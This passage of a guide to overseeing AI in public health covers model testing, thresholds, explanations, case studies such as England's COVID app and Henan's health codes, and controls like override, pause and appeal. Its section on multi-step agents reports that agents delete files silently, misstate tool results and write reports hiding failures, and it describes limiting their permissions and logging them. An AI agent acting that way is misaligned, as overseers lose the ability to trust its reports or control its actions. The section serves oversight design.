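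The county could run a similar test on neighbourhoods that had no overdose death the year before. Suppose the model found 29 of the 30 neighbourhoods where deaths had happened before, but only 11 of the 20 where they were new. Its overall sensitivity would still be 80%, yet it would miss almost half of the places that outreach workers were least likely to know about. With only 20 such neighbourhoods, the model's true sensitivity in new ones could be anywhere from 34% to 74%, so the county would need more data before relying on that estimate.

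### A threshold for tuberculosis screening

Suppose an agency uses software to read the chest X-rays of 100,000 people, a method WHO recommends in some settings, and 1% of them have tuberculosis. Everyone the software flags gets a laboratory test. The agency is choosing between two thresholds:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
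| Cases found | 900 | 800 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 29,700 | 9,900 |
| Share of flagged people who have tuberculosis | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The lower threshold finds 100 more cases but produces 19,800 more false alarms, or 198 for each extra case. Further analysis of the X-rays cannot show whether this is worthwhile. A false alarm means a laboratory test and some anxious days, while a missed case may go untreated and infect other people. If each test costs $10, the lower threshold costs about $1,990 per extra case found. Health ministers might disagree about whether that is a good use of the money.

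The trade-off also depends on p, the share of people screened who have the disease:

extra false alarms per extra case = (1 − p)/p × (loss of specificity)/(gain in sensitivity)

At 1% prevalence, this is 99 × 0.20/0.10 = 198. In a prison where 5% of people had tuberculosis, it would be 38, and in a town where 0.1% had it, nearly 2,000. A single national threshold would therefore mean a very different trade-off in each place, even if the software worked equally well in all of them.

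Limited laboratory capacity can make the higher threshold the better choice. The lower threshold uses 30,600 tests to find 900 cases. With the same number of tests, the agency could use the higher threshold to screen about 286,000 people and find nearly 2,300 cases, provided it could take that many X-rays and the disease was equally common among the extra people. The programme's director has to make this decision, ideally with the head of the laboratory and people who have had tuberculosis. An analyst who only wanted the best accuracy score might not consider how many tests the laboratory can do.

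### Silent trials and limited launches

In a **silent trial**, the agency runs the software on live data and logs its outputs, but nobody uses them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends this to check local accuracy, subgroup results and the expected number of alerts. The trial may also reveal problems that a test on tidy old records can miss, such as late or missing reports.

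Somebody has to decide how long the silent trial should last. The county's model forecasts six months at a time, and records of overdose deaths can take months longer to arrive. During that time, the county would have a list of places where people were likely to die but wouldn't use it to decide where to send help. A long silent trial is easier to justify for software that recommends isolation orders than for software that guides naloxone outreach. The health officer should also decide in advance whether staff may act if the software flags something urgent during the trial, such as a possible measles cluster.

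A silent trial can't show whether using the model saves lives, because nobody acts on it. The county needs a limited launch with a comparison group to find that out. The fairest method is a lottery that gives half the districts model-guided outreach first while the rest continue as before. If that isn't possible, the county could use a regression discontinuity design, which compares neighbourhoods just above the cutoff with those just below it. Neighbourhoods ranked 130th and 140th probably have similar risks, but only the first gets a visit.

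Deaths alone may be too rare to give an answer. If 25 neighbourhoods had a death in one half of the county and 20 in the other, the difference could easily be chance. The county could also count the naloxone kits people received and used, and check whether outreach workers went to the flagged neighbourhoods.

### Deciding when to switch the model off

Drift can make a model worse after launch, for example when a new drug reaches parts of the county that had few overdoses before. Once people depend on a model, they find it hard to judge a falling score fairly, so the health officer should set a rule before launch for when to stop using it.

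A strict rule will sometimes suspend a model that is working normally. The table assumes that 50 neighbourhoods have a death in each six-month period, and that the model's chance of finding each one doesn't depend on whether it finds the others.

| Suspend the model if sensitivity falls below | Chance of suspending a model whose true sensitivity is still 80% | Chance of catching a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|
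| 75% | 19% | 99% |
| 70% | 3% | 90% |
| 65% | Under 1% | 76% |

The 75% rule would suspend a good model about once every two and a half years. That might be acceptable if the outreach team had a decent substitute, such as last year's list of worst-hit neighbourhoods, but not if it had none.

Successful outreach can also trigger the rule that switches the model off when sensitivity falls below 70%. Suppose outreach prevents every death in half of the 40 neighbourhoods that the model correctly flagged. Deaths then occur in 20 flagged neighbourhoods and the same ten unflagged ones, so measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and positive predictive value falls from 30% to 15%.

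The rule should therefore only suspend the model and start an investigation. An epidemiologist can check whether deaths fell in flagged neighbourhoods or rose in unflagged ones, and compare districts that started outreach at different times. The health officer could then decide whether to restart the model, have an analyst recalibrate it, or retire it.

Deaths take months to appear in the records, so the county also needs earlier warnings. Software can check every week whether ambulance records have stopped arriving, more addresses are missing, or the scores have shifted sharply. Any of these changes is a reason for someone to investigate, though the checks can't show that the model is wrong.

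### How feature attribution works

Test results can reveal that a model fails without showing why. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries, makes explainability one of six principles for trustworthy AI in health care. A common way to explain a model's score is feature attribution, which attributes part of the score to each input.

One popular method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. Suppose the county's model uses only ambulance call-outs and last year's deaths, and estimates a 25% risk of a death in one neighbourhood.

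| What the model knows about the neighbourhood | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 5% (the county average) |
| Call-outs only | 15% |
| Last year's deaths only | 11% |
| Both inputs | 25% |

The credit for call-outs depends on which of the two facts enters the calculation first. Call-outs add 10 points if they come first and 14 if they come second, so SHAP gives them the average, 12. Last year's deaths add 6 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, for an average of 8. The two averages add up to 20 points, the difference between this neighbourhood's score and the county average.

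With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. Ten inputs have about 3.6 million orders, so the software usually estimates the answer or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model. It also has to simulate not knowing an input, often by substituting values from other neighbourhoods. This can produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as a place with 200 call-outs and no residents.

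For images, the explanation is often a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the output. It may highlight the lungs without showing what the model detected there.

SHAP describes how the model reached its score, not what causes overdoses. Call-outs add 12 points here, but if the county discouraged people from calling ambulances, the score would fall and more people might die. SHAP cannot show that the model has the wrong target. For the American algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, SHAP would probably have listed past spending and diagnoses, which would have looked sensible. It also assigns no points to factors missing from the data, such as fear of the police.

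Some critics doubt that these methods describe the model well. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. The paper still defends the methods, partly because human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and people still find those reasons useful.

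### What explanations have exposed

The COVID-19 X-ray models are the best argument for explanations. The test on outside images showed that something was wrong, and heatmaps then helped DeGrave and colleagues find out what. The models often relied on the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, on arrows added to the image, and on the edges of the picture. To confirm this, the researchers swapped the side markers between positive and negative images, which changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

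This approach could also expose a shortcut that works in every hospital, which an outside test would miss. But it takes many images. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that an AI system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with the problems becoming clear only after looking at many.

Finding a pattern in a model's predictions is easier than knowing what it means. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes software that alters one feature of a medical image at a time and shows how a model's prediction changes. One model predicted from photographs of the eye whether a person had low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Adding eyeliner to a photograph made the model more likely to predict low haemoglobin.

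*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes how such findings were interpreted by a panel of four of the AI's developers, two doctors, two social scientists and a researcher who studied how people use medical devices. The doctors and developers first described each pattern and suggested a medical reason for it. The other three then looked for other explanations. Finally, the whole panel discussed the evidence and agreed on one of four verdicts, ranging from a known medical sign to a probable bias.

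On the eyeliner, the doctors pointed out that anaemia is linked to menstruation and that women are more likely to wear make-up. The social scientists asked whether the pattern would hold in a dataset of women only, or among people with different skin tones. These questions are useful because someone can test them.

Another pattern mainly reflected who was in the data. A grey ring around the cornea made a model less likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar, even though both the ring and high blood sugar tend to become more common with age. The photographs came from a diabetes eye-screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

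Nobody has shown that such panels make models safer. Bennett and colleagues did not compare the panel with an ordinary review, and the panel's conclusions were hypotheses that still needed testing. All nine members worked for Google, directly or through a contractor, and Google had built the AI, so the panel was not an independent check. It included no patients. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been wise to recruit Black members with experience of racism, because racism persists in health care.

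UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI* recommends adding patient advocates and community members to the review panel, and lists questions for the panel to ask, such as whether a pattern reflects a social problem rather than a medical one. In the county, SHAP might show that the model gives lower scores to neighbourhoods where many people speak little English. An analyst could take this to mean lower risk, but an outreach worker might explain that people there rarely call ambulances.

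### Whether explanations help people making decisions

There is much weaker evidence for giving explanations to a nurse or outreach supervisor, who has perhaps a minute to consider one output, than to a panel that has weeks to study thousands.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large 2023 trial in which 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of patients' respiratory failure. They were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with heatmaps. The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover from the bad advice,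 even though they clearly highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density.

More recent results are similar. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped people from accepting wrong answers:

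| Effect on safety | Studies |
|---|---|
| Better | 2 |
| Mixed | 1 |
| None | 1 |
| Worse | 2 |

In one of the two studies with worse results, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where it was wrong. Both successful studies used explanations designed to slow people down or to present the case for competing answers. Six studies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the 51 studies at high risk of bias, often because they involved fewer than ten clinicians.

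Explanations can also have no effect on average while helping some people and hurting others. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. On their own, they were off by an average of 23.5 days. Their error fell to 15.7 days when they saw the AI's estimate and to 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation, though the second improvement could have been chance. Some did worse with the explanation, and the researchers couldn't predict which ones from anything they knew about the clinicians beforehand. The clinicians became slightly more confident. The AI alone was off by 9.4 days, less than the clinicians at every stage, although they don't normally estimate age by eye.

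Explanations have helped in other studies. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heatmaps than without them. With heatmaps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study of clinical advice with a similar result.

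The difference may depend partly on whether people can recognise a bad explanation. A radiologist who knows what a lesion looks like can check the highlighted spot, but a supervisor who reads that call-outs added 12 points has nothing to check it against. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that a neat explanation can encourage people to look for evidence that fits the model's answer, particularly when they are short of time.

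An agency shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until it has tested them on its own staff. It could give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong outputs, with explanations for a randomly chosen half. If the explanations don't help reviewers catch more errors, or if they lead reviewers to reject more correct outputs, the agency should show the explanations only to its analysts.

### Forecasts by people and by models

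Epidemic forecasts are useful for comparing people with models because the outcome is usually known within weeks. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse et al., 2022) found that a crowd of researchers and volunteers predicted cases better than the combined models, but the models predicted deaths better. This makes sense because deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can use the latest case counts to predict them. Cases depend more on things people learn from the news, such as new restrictions.

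Models have improved since then. In the 2025–26 season, AI-written models matched or beat CDC's ensembles. But they were competing with models built by experts, so the result doesn't show how well people would have done using judgment alone.

An agency can combine a model's forecasts with an epidemiologist's. Suppose the model's forecasts of hospital admissions have a typical error of 10 and the epidemiologist's have a typical error of 12. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of √(10² + 12²)/2, or about 7.8, which is better than either alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 10.4, slightly worse than the model alone.

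Epidemiologists are therefore most useful when they have information the model lacks, such as a call from a hospital that has just changed its admission rules. To avoid anchoring on the model's forecast, they should submit their own before they see it. If they also adjust the model's forecast, the agency should save the original and adjusted versions and score both at the end of the season. It can then stop making the kinds of adjustment that don't improve the forecast.

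### When software can grade other software

Unlike a forecast, which can eventually be checked against what happened, a chatbot's answer about vaccines needs a grader. Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a second AI to grade the answers against a written list of requirements.

Before relying on an automated grader, the agency needs to know how many bad answers it catches and how many good ones it rejects, just as with human reviewers. High agreement with experts isn't enough. In a UC Davis pilot of software that writes up medical appointments, 94.7% of the notes had no significant errors, so a grader that approved every note would have agreed 94.7% of the time with experts who judged every note correctly, while missing every significant error.

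Experts also make mistakes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI and human staff extracted hospital quality measures from records. When they disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. Someone who doesn't know which answer came from the AI should therefore settle the disagreements before the agency uses expert ratings to judge a grader.

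Even an imperfect grader can estimate an error rate if the agency knows how imperfect it is. Suppose experts find that a grader flags 80% of a chatbot's bad answers and 5% of its good ones. If it flags 12% of all answers, the true share of bad answers is

(12% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 9.3%

If the agency switches to a new chatbot and the grader flags only 7% of answers, the same calculation gives an error rate of 2.7%. But the new chatbot's mistakes may be harder to spot. If the grader catches only 40% of them, the true error rate is 5.7%. Experts therefore need to grade a new sample whenever the chatbot or the grader changes.

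Software can do most of the grading if the answers are clearly right or wrong, such as the number of cases in an outbreak summary, and if it agrees with experts about as closely as experts agree with one another. That agreement must hold for bad answers as well as good ones. Experts should keep grading answers that could do serious harm, such as advice to someone describing an overdose, because a grader that catches 80% of harmful mistakes still misses one in five.

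## Acting on the final output

A model that has passed its tests can still do harm when an agency acts on its output. Agencies have divided this step between software and people in very different ways. Some phone apps advised millions of people to stay at home without anyone reviewing their cases, while officials in one Chinese city changed people's health status by hand.

### Exposure alerts without case review

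During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries released exposure notification apps. Phones that came near each other exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. If a user later tested positive and agreed to share the result, other users' phones checked for that person's codes, estimated how close and how long the contact had been, and showed an alert if the risk was above a threshold. In the system that Apple and Google designed, each phone did this matching itself to protect privacy, so health authority staff didn't know who received alerts and couldn't review them individually.

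In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) studied the app for England and Wales, which sent about 1.7 million alerts between September and December 2020. About 6% of the people alerted went on to develop symptoms and test positive, similar to the share among contacts found by human tracers. The researchers estimated that the app had prevented 284,000 cases by one method and 594,000 by another. If health workers had spent five minutes on each alert, the work would have taken about 142,000 hours, and alerts would have arrived later.

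The app's alerts were only advice, which helped. People were legally required to isolate if a contact tracer told them to, but not if the app did, so each user made the final decision.

In July 2021 the app sent more than 600,000 alerts in one week, and employers complained of staff shortages. The government then changed the app so that, when an infected person had no symptoms, it looked for contacts from the two days before the positive test instead of five. This was oversight from over the loop, because the government changed the app's rule rather than individual alerts. Someone checking alerts one at a time could have judged whether a contact was risky, but could not have decided how many missed infections the country should accept to keep shops open.

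### Software in place of an X-ray reader

In its 2021 guidelines on tuberculosis screening, WHO accepted that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Qin and colleagues (2021) had tested five programs on X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh, and all five did better than the three radiologists they were compared with.

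An agency could have a human reader review each of the software's flags before the laboratory test. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, the lower threshold finds 900 cases and produces 29,700 false alarms. If the reader dismissed half the false alarms and a tenth of the real cases, the programme would save 14,940 tests and miss 90 cases. That might be worthwhile if tests were very scarce, but many places that need the software have few radiologists to spare.

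To find any of the 100 people whose tuberculosis the software missed, a radiologist would have to read a sample of the X-rays it cleared and refer anyone with a doubtful X-ray for testing.

### Quarantine by phone location

In March 2020 the Israeli government authorised the Shin Bet, the country's internal security service, to use phone location data to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The health ministry then texted them orders to quarantine. Like contact-tracing apps, the system worked without staff interviewing each contact, but people had to obey these messages.

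Phone location is too imprecise to show reliably whether two people sat at the same table or were on different floors of the same building. People could appeal, but when the programme resumed in July 2020, so many called the ministry that its phone lines were overloaded. According to Israeli press reports, the ministry accepted more than half of the appeals it processed that month.

More than half of the appeals succeeded, but the error rate among all orders may differ. Someone who had been at home alone at the time of the supposed contact had more reason to appeal than someone who had been at a crowded wedding. Some people may also have obeyed a wrong order because they couldn't get through to appeal. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people appeal and 55 succeed. The ministry then knows that at least 5.5% of its orders were wrong, but not how many of the other 900 were. It could have estimated the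 error rate by phoning a random sample of people who hadn't appealed.

A short call before each order would have prevented many mistakes. A tracer could have asked, for instance, where the person was on Tuesday afternoon and whether anyone else was in the room. These calls would have taken time and staff, which the government was short of. As a compromise, it could have immediately sent people a message advising them to stay at home, and made that advice binding only after a tracer had confirmed the contact.

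Israel's Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the government could not continue the tracking without legislation. In March 2021 it restricted the tracking mainly to cases where an infected person would not cooperate with contact tracers. The second ruling reduced the number of people the system could wrongly confine, but it did not require anyone to review the remaining orders.

### England's shielding list

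In February 2021 the National Health Service (NHS) in England used a model called QCovid to find more people at high risk from COVID-19. Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020) had developed it from the health records of millions of adults. It estimates a person's risk from factors such as age, ethnicity, weight, medical conditions and the deprivation of the area where they live. The NHS used the model to add about 1.7 million people to the list of people the government advised to shield, which meant staying at home as much as possible. Clinicians could amend the list, so a family doctor who knew that a patient's record was out of date could take that patient off it.

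Being on the list had two effects, which called for different degrees of oversight. People who hadn't yet been vaccinated could get a vaccine sooner, and a mistake meant a fairly healthy person got one a few weeks early. People on the list were also advised to shield by avoiding other people, and a mistake there could keep a healthy person from seeing others or working for weeks. The NHS could have sent the vaccine invitations automatically and asked doctors to check the advice to shield.

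Checking everyone would have been hard, though. England had roughly 6,600 general practices, so each would have had about 260 patients to review. At ten minutes per patient, that is 43 hours of work per practice during a vaccination campaign. The government ended the advice to shield about six weeks after expanding the list, so some reviews might have come too late to matter. Doctors could have started with patients whose scores depended on a missing or very old record, because they were the most likely to be on the list by mistake.

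### One radiologist or two

Breast screening programmes in Europe commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared this practice, without AI, with using software to help decide how many radiologists should read each scan. In the AI group, the software scored every scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

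Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported the full results in "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...". Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. An interim analysis had found that the AI group had a 44% lower reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

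Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial therefore also counted **interval cancers**, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. They were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that the new arrangement was no worse, but doesn't establish that it prevents interval cancers.

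A radiologist read every scan, so the trial can't show what would happen if software alone cleared the low-scoring ones, which would save much more work. It also can't separate the benefit of the scores from that of the marks on the images. It is still unusually strong evidence for giving doubtful cases more human attention than routine ones, because it comes from real screening and followed the women long enough to count missed cancers.

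### Directing overdose prevention

In each of these programmes, software started an action that a person might then stop or change. The Rhode Island overdose forecasts, by contrast, had no effect until someone chose to use them. They were part of a trial called PROVIDENT, which randomly assigned the state's 39 cities and towns to two groups. Outreach organisations could see the model's flags in only one group.

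People had already made several decisions about the output. *Stemming the Tide of the US Overdose Crisis* (Cerdá, Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that local partners said they could cover about a fifth of neighbourhoods in six months, so the model flagged that share. The partners also worried that some towns would get nothing, so the researchers made the model flag at least one neighbourhood in every town. This rule could determine up to 39 of the 162 neighbourhoods flagged in the first period, so some flags may have gone to places with lower predicted risk. The partners made this choice openly, and it is a defensible one about fairness between towns.

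The researchers aimed to prevent 40% of overdose deaths in five years, so they checked that the flagged neighbourhoods would contain at least 40% of deaths. But predicting deaths is much easier than preventing them. If the flagged neighbourhoods contained exactly 40% of deaths, outreach would have to prevent all of them to meet the target.

It also depended on staff using the forecasts. Skinner, Neill and colleagues, in *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, tracked 36 users at the three organisations. The table shows the share of high-risk neighbourhoods that at least one user clicked on.

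| Forecast period | Users could see the flag | Flag was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 – June 2022 | 91.6% | 52.2% |
| June – November 2022 | 28.7% | 10.3% |
| November 2022 – July 2023 | 61.1% | 43.3% |
| July – December 2023 | 54.2% | 22.7% |
| December 2023 – July 2024 | 31.5% | 32.9% |

At first, users looked at nearly all the flagged neighbourhoods. By the last period they looked at fewer than a third, and the flags no longer made any difference. Skinner and colleagues suggest that the effect of the early training wore off, and that some users kept returning to neighbourhoods the model had flagged before.

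The map also drew attention away from unflagged neighbourhoods. In towns where users could see the forecasts, they clicked on 7.4% of the neighbourhoods that the model had never flagged during the fourth period, compared with 18% in towns where they couldn't. Checking fewer of them could be a sensible way to save time, but more than half of overdose deaths may occur outside the fifth of neighbourhoods that the model flags.

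A click doesn't show that staff visited a neighbourhood, and users completed planning or assessment surveys for only 84 neighbourhoods. Suppose outreach prevents a quarter of the deaths wherever staff go, and the flagged neighbourhoods contain 40% of the state's deaths, spread evenly among them. Visiting all of them would reduce deaths across the state by 10%, while visiting 31.5% of them would reduce deaths by about 3%. A disappointing trial result could therefore mean that the model was bad, that outreach didn't work, or that too few people used the forecasts.

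According to the registration republished by Syfrah (2021), the trial's main outcome was the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents. The trial ended in August 2024, and the investigators posted results in April 2026. NDARC's *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026) announces a webinar on the findings that month but gives no figures. The engagement study alone is no reason to think the forecasts saved lives.

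More automation might have helped here. The software could have put every flagged neighbourhood on the outreach schedule by default and let a supervisor remove any after giving a reason. Staff would still have had the final say, but no neighbourhood would have missed out just because nobody had time to open a map.

A default of this kind can misdirect help if its data are outdated or incomplete. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed a prototype overdose risk map to 11 officials from three health departments in Pennsylvania. The model scored people from their prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and the map averaged the scores by area. The officials liked the map but doubted the data. One pointed out that "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago", because illegal drugs such as fentanyl now cause more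 of the deaths. Another said that people with no prescriptions, who were missing from the data, might be at greater risk. If the departments had automatically sent staff to the highest-scoring areas, they might have repeatedly missed the people they most wanted to reach.

The officials also thought the map could help them persuade others to act, including local government and the police. Gray and colleagues report that users in Rhode Island, by contrast, had to agree not to share the forecasts with the police. A health department should decide who gets the output before it decides how staff may override it.

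Researchers are also testing what should happen after a model flags a patient. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a randomised trial in primary care of prompts that encourage safer opioid prescribing for patients whose model-predicted risk is elevated. The main analysis covers 798 patients, and the researchers expect results by mid-2027.

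### Street-care teams in Bogotá

A proposal from Colombia would have a street-care worker judge every case. Ordoñez, Ordoñez and Gonzalez-Sanabria (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based prediction of diseases among homeless populations in Bogotá*, trained a model on 10,478 records from the city's 2024 census of homeless people. The worker would enter a person's details, and the software would show a risk level, the factors behind it and a suggested priority. The worker could accept, adjust or discard the suggestion before arranging care. Nobody has yet tested this in the field.

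The worker's role matters a great deal because the model's sensitivity is 57%. Among 1,000 people with one of the five diseases it covers, it would find about 570 and miss 430. Its flags are usually right. The abstract gives its accuracy as 0.91, but the results table lists that figure as precision (positive predictive value). At that precision, there would be about 56 false flags alongside the 570 correct ones.

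The county's outreach supervisor sees only a list of flagged neighbourhoods, but the worker meets everyone whose details they enter, including people with low scores, and can notice a persistent cough. However, a low score might reassure the worker. The software should make it as easy to raise a low priority as to lower a high one, and programmes should keep offering tuberculosis tests to people the model hasn't flagged.

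It is also unclear what the model has learned. Ordoñez and colleagues say they excluded the diagnoses that defined the target from the inputs, but they report hypertension, diabetes and HIV as the strongest predictors. If the model did use those diagnoses, it was partly predicting what it had already been given, and would be less useful for finding undiagnosed illness. The census also recorded only what people said about their health, and some may have hidden a stigmatised illness such as HIV. Somebody needs to resolve both problems before a pilot, because street workers can't resolve them while using the model.

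### When officials misuse the system

During the pandemic, residents of China needed a health code on their phones to travel and to enter many public places. A green code let them move freely, while a red one could mean quarantine. In June 2022, people who couldn't withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to complain, and found that their codes had turned red. City investigators later found that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors who posed no known health risk. The city punished five officials.

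Requiring a human decision would not have prevented this, since the officials made the decision themselves. They needed stricter limits. The system could have blocked red codes without a positive test or a recorded exposure, and someone outside the officials' chain of command could have approved any exceptions. Software can also help check people's decisions. A daily search for red codes with no medical reason would have found the depositors quickly, but the results would have needed to go to someone independent enough to act on them.

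Israel's appeals and Henan's red codes call for almost opposite fixes. Israel's system needed someone to review more of its orders before they took effect, while Henan's needed to make it harder for officials to intervene. An agency therefore has to decide whether to involve people and what each of them may change.

### Override, pause and appeal

**Advance authority** is permission, agreed before launch, for a named person to act without asking first. The county could let its duty epidemiologist suspend automatic measles alerts at any hour, but allow only the health officer to restart them. Stopping should usually be easier than restarting, because a junior employee who notices a fault at 2 a.m. may not be able to reach anyone senior. The opposite could be true of a system that people depend on minute by minute, such as one that sorts emergency calls, because staff would need a working substitute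 before they could safely switch it off.

An **override** changes one output, but it may have no effect unless it reaches every connected system. In the ArriveCAN case, border officers assessed travellers correctly while the app kept sending them quarantine messages. Before launch, the county could enter a fictional neighbourhood, override its flag and check that the neighbourhood disappears from the schedule, the map and the workers' phones. The supervisor should be able to add places the system missed (false negatives) as well as remove places it flagged wrongly (false positives).

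Campbell recommends letting officials log their disagreements with a model and using them to retrain it. The model could then learn things that staff know and the data don't show, but it could also learn the staff's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight becomes training data and makes later systems worse. For example, if a tired supervisor approves 50 routes without reading them, all 50 may enter the training data as correct answers. The county should check the logged disagreements, and a sample of the approvals, against what happened afterwards before it uses either for training.

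A **pause** stops the whole system. It prevents new errors but doesn't fix messages that people have already received or visits that workers have already cancelled, so staff need a way to find everyone affected and send a correction. They also need to know what will happen to cases still in the queue. If the county pauses its outreach software on a Monday, workers should have last week's routes or a handwritten list to use on Tuesday.

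None of this works without **logs**. A useful log entry records the output, the model version, what the reviewer could see, what they did and why, and what happened next. The county can test its log by picking one decision from three months ago and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct it. The log will hold sensitive information, so access to it needs to be limited.

**Notice** tells people that software contributed to a decision, what the decision was based on and how to challenge it. A quarantine message could give the date, approximate time and place of the supposed contact, as far as possible without identifying the infected person. If the message is only "You were near a confirmed case", the recipient has no details to dispute. Nobody receives a letter when the county ranks neighbourhoods, so it would have to publish its method instead, without releasing a map that might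 draw police to those areas.

The agency should decide appeals against quarantine orders quickly. If quarantine lasts 14 days and the agency takes 10 to answer, a successful appeal saves the person only four days. The agency could promise an answer within 24 hours and offer a test in the meantime. Suspending every order during an appeal would be riskier, since some of the people appealing will be infectious. The reviewer should also look for other people affected by the same fault. If one order was wrong because phone signals can't be used to tell the floors of an apartment building apart, the agency should recheck every order from that building.

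### AI agents that carry out many steps

These controls become harder to use when an AI agent carries out a series of tasks. Suppose the county asks an agent to investigate a rise in food poisoning. The agent gathers laboratory reports, merges duplicate patient records, identifies a restaurant that many of the patients visited, drafts a warning and emails local clinics. If the job takes 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of investigations will contain at least one error. An early mistake, such as merging the records of two patients with the same name, can affect every later step.

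Reading an agent's final report isn't enough to check what it did. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that delete files without saying so, misstate what another program returned, or write reports that conceal failures. They also cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Testing before launch helps less with a flexible agent than with a forecasting model, because nobody can list every sequence of actions the agent might take. Asking people to approve each step doesn't solve the problem either, because they stop paying attention.

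A more practical method is to limit what the agent can do and save human approval for steps that are hard to undo. One careful approval at such a step is probably more useful than 20 quick ones. The food poisoning agent could search records, run calculations and write drafts without asking. It could work on a copy of the patient list, so that an analyst could reverse a bad merge. But it would not have the password to email clinics or publish a warning. An epidemiologist would do both after checking the original laboratory reports.

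The log should come from the systems the agent uses, such as the email server and the patient database, rather than from the agent's own account of its work. Pausing the agent also has to stop any other agents it has started and cancel messages waiting to go out. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in points of friction that make overseers stop and think. Their paper is a position paper that draws heavily on research about programmers, so an agency should test such features on its own staff before relying on them.

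### Emergency orders

Orders that close businesses, confine people or suspend laws should stay with officials, even when an agent could prepare and send them in seconds. Campbell points out that emergencies usually begin with a severe lack of information while many people demand urgent action. A model has the least data to learn from at that point. Officials lack information too, but they have legal powers, answer to voters, and can consult the groups the orders would burden.

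Leaving the decision to an official needn't slow the response much. Software can estimate how many hospital beds an epidemic will fill, compare the likely effects of several measures and draft an order for each. An official can then read the options, question the experts and sign an order within an hour. Campbell recommends that experts validate a model's output before any high-stakes decision, and that officials tell the public from the start that the advice may change as they learn more.

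Some warnings can't wait an hour. If a sensor detects a dangerous chemical in the water supply at night, the county may want to alert residents by phone immediately. The health officer can authorise the alert in advance by approving the sensor, the threshold and the exact words of the message, so that the software carries out a decision a person has already made. Advance approval suits a warning not to drink the water for a few hours, because a false alarm does limited harm and a second message can correct it. It wouldn't suit an order confining a neighbourhood, because the right decision depends on who lives there, what help they will get and how long the order will last.

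An official's signature isn't a sufficient safeguard. In 2022, officials in Henan, China, used COVID health codes to restrict the movement of bank depositors who were trying to recover their frozen savings. An emergency order should state its legal basis and health purpose, and expire on a fixed date unless an official renews it. Software can send reminders as the date approaches, but shouldn't be able to renew the order.
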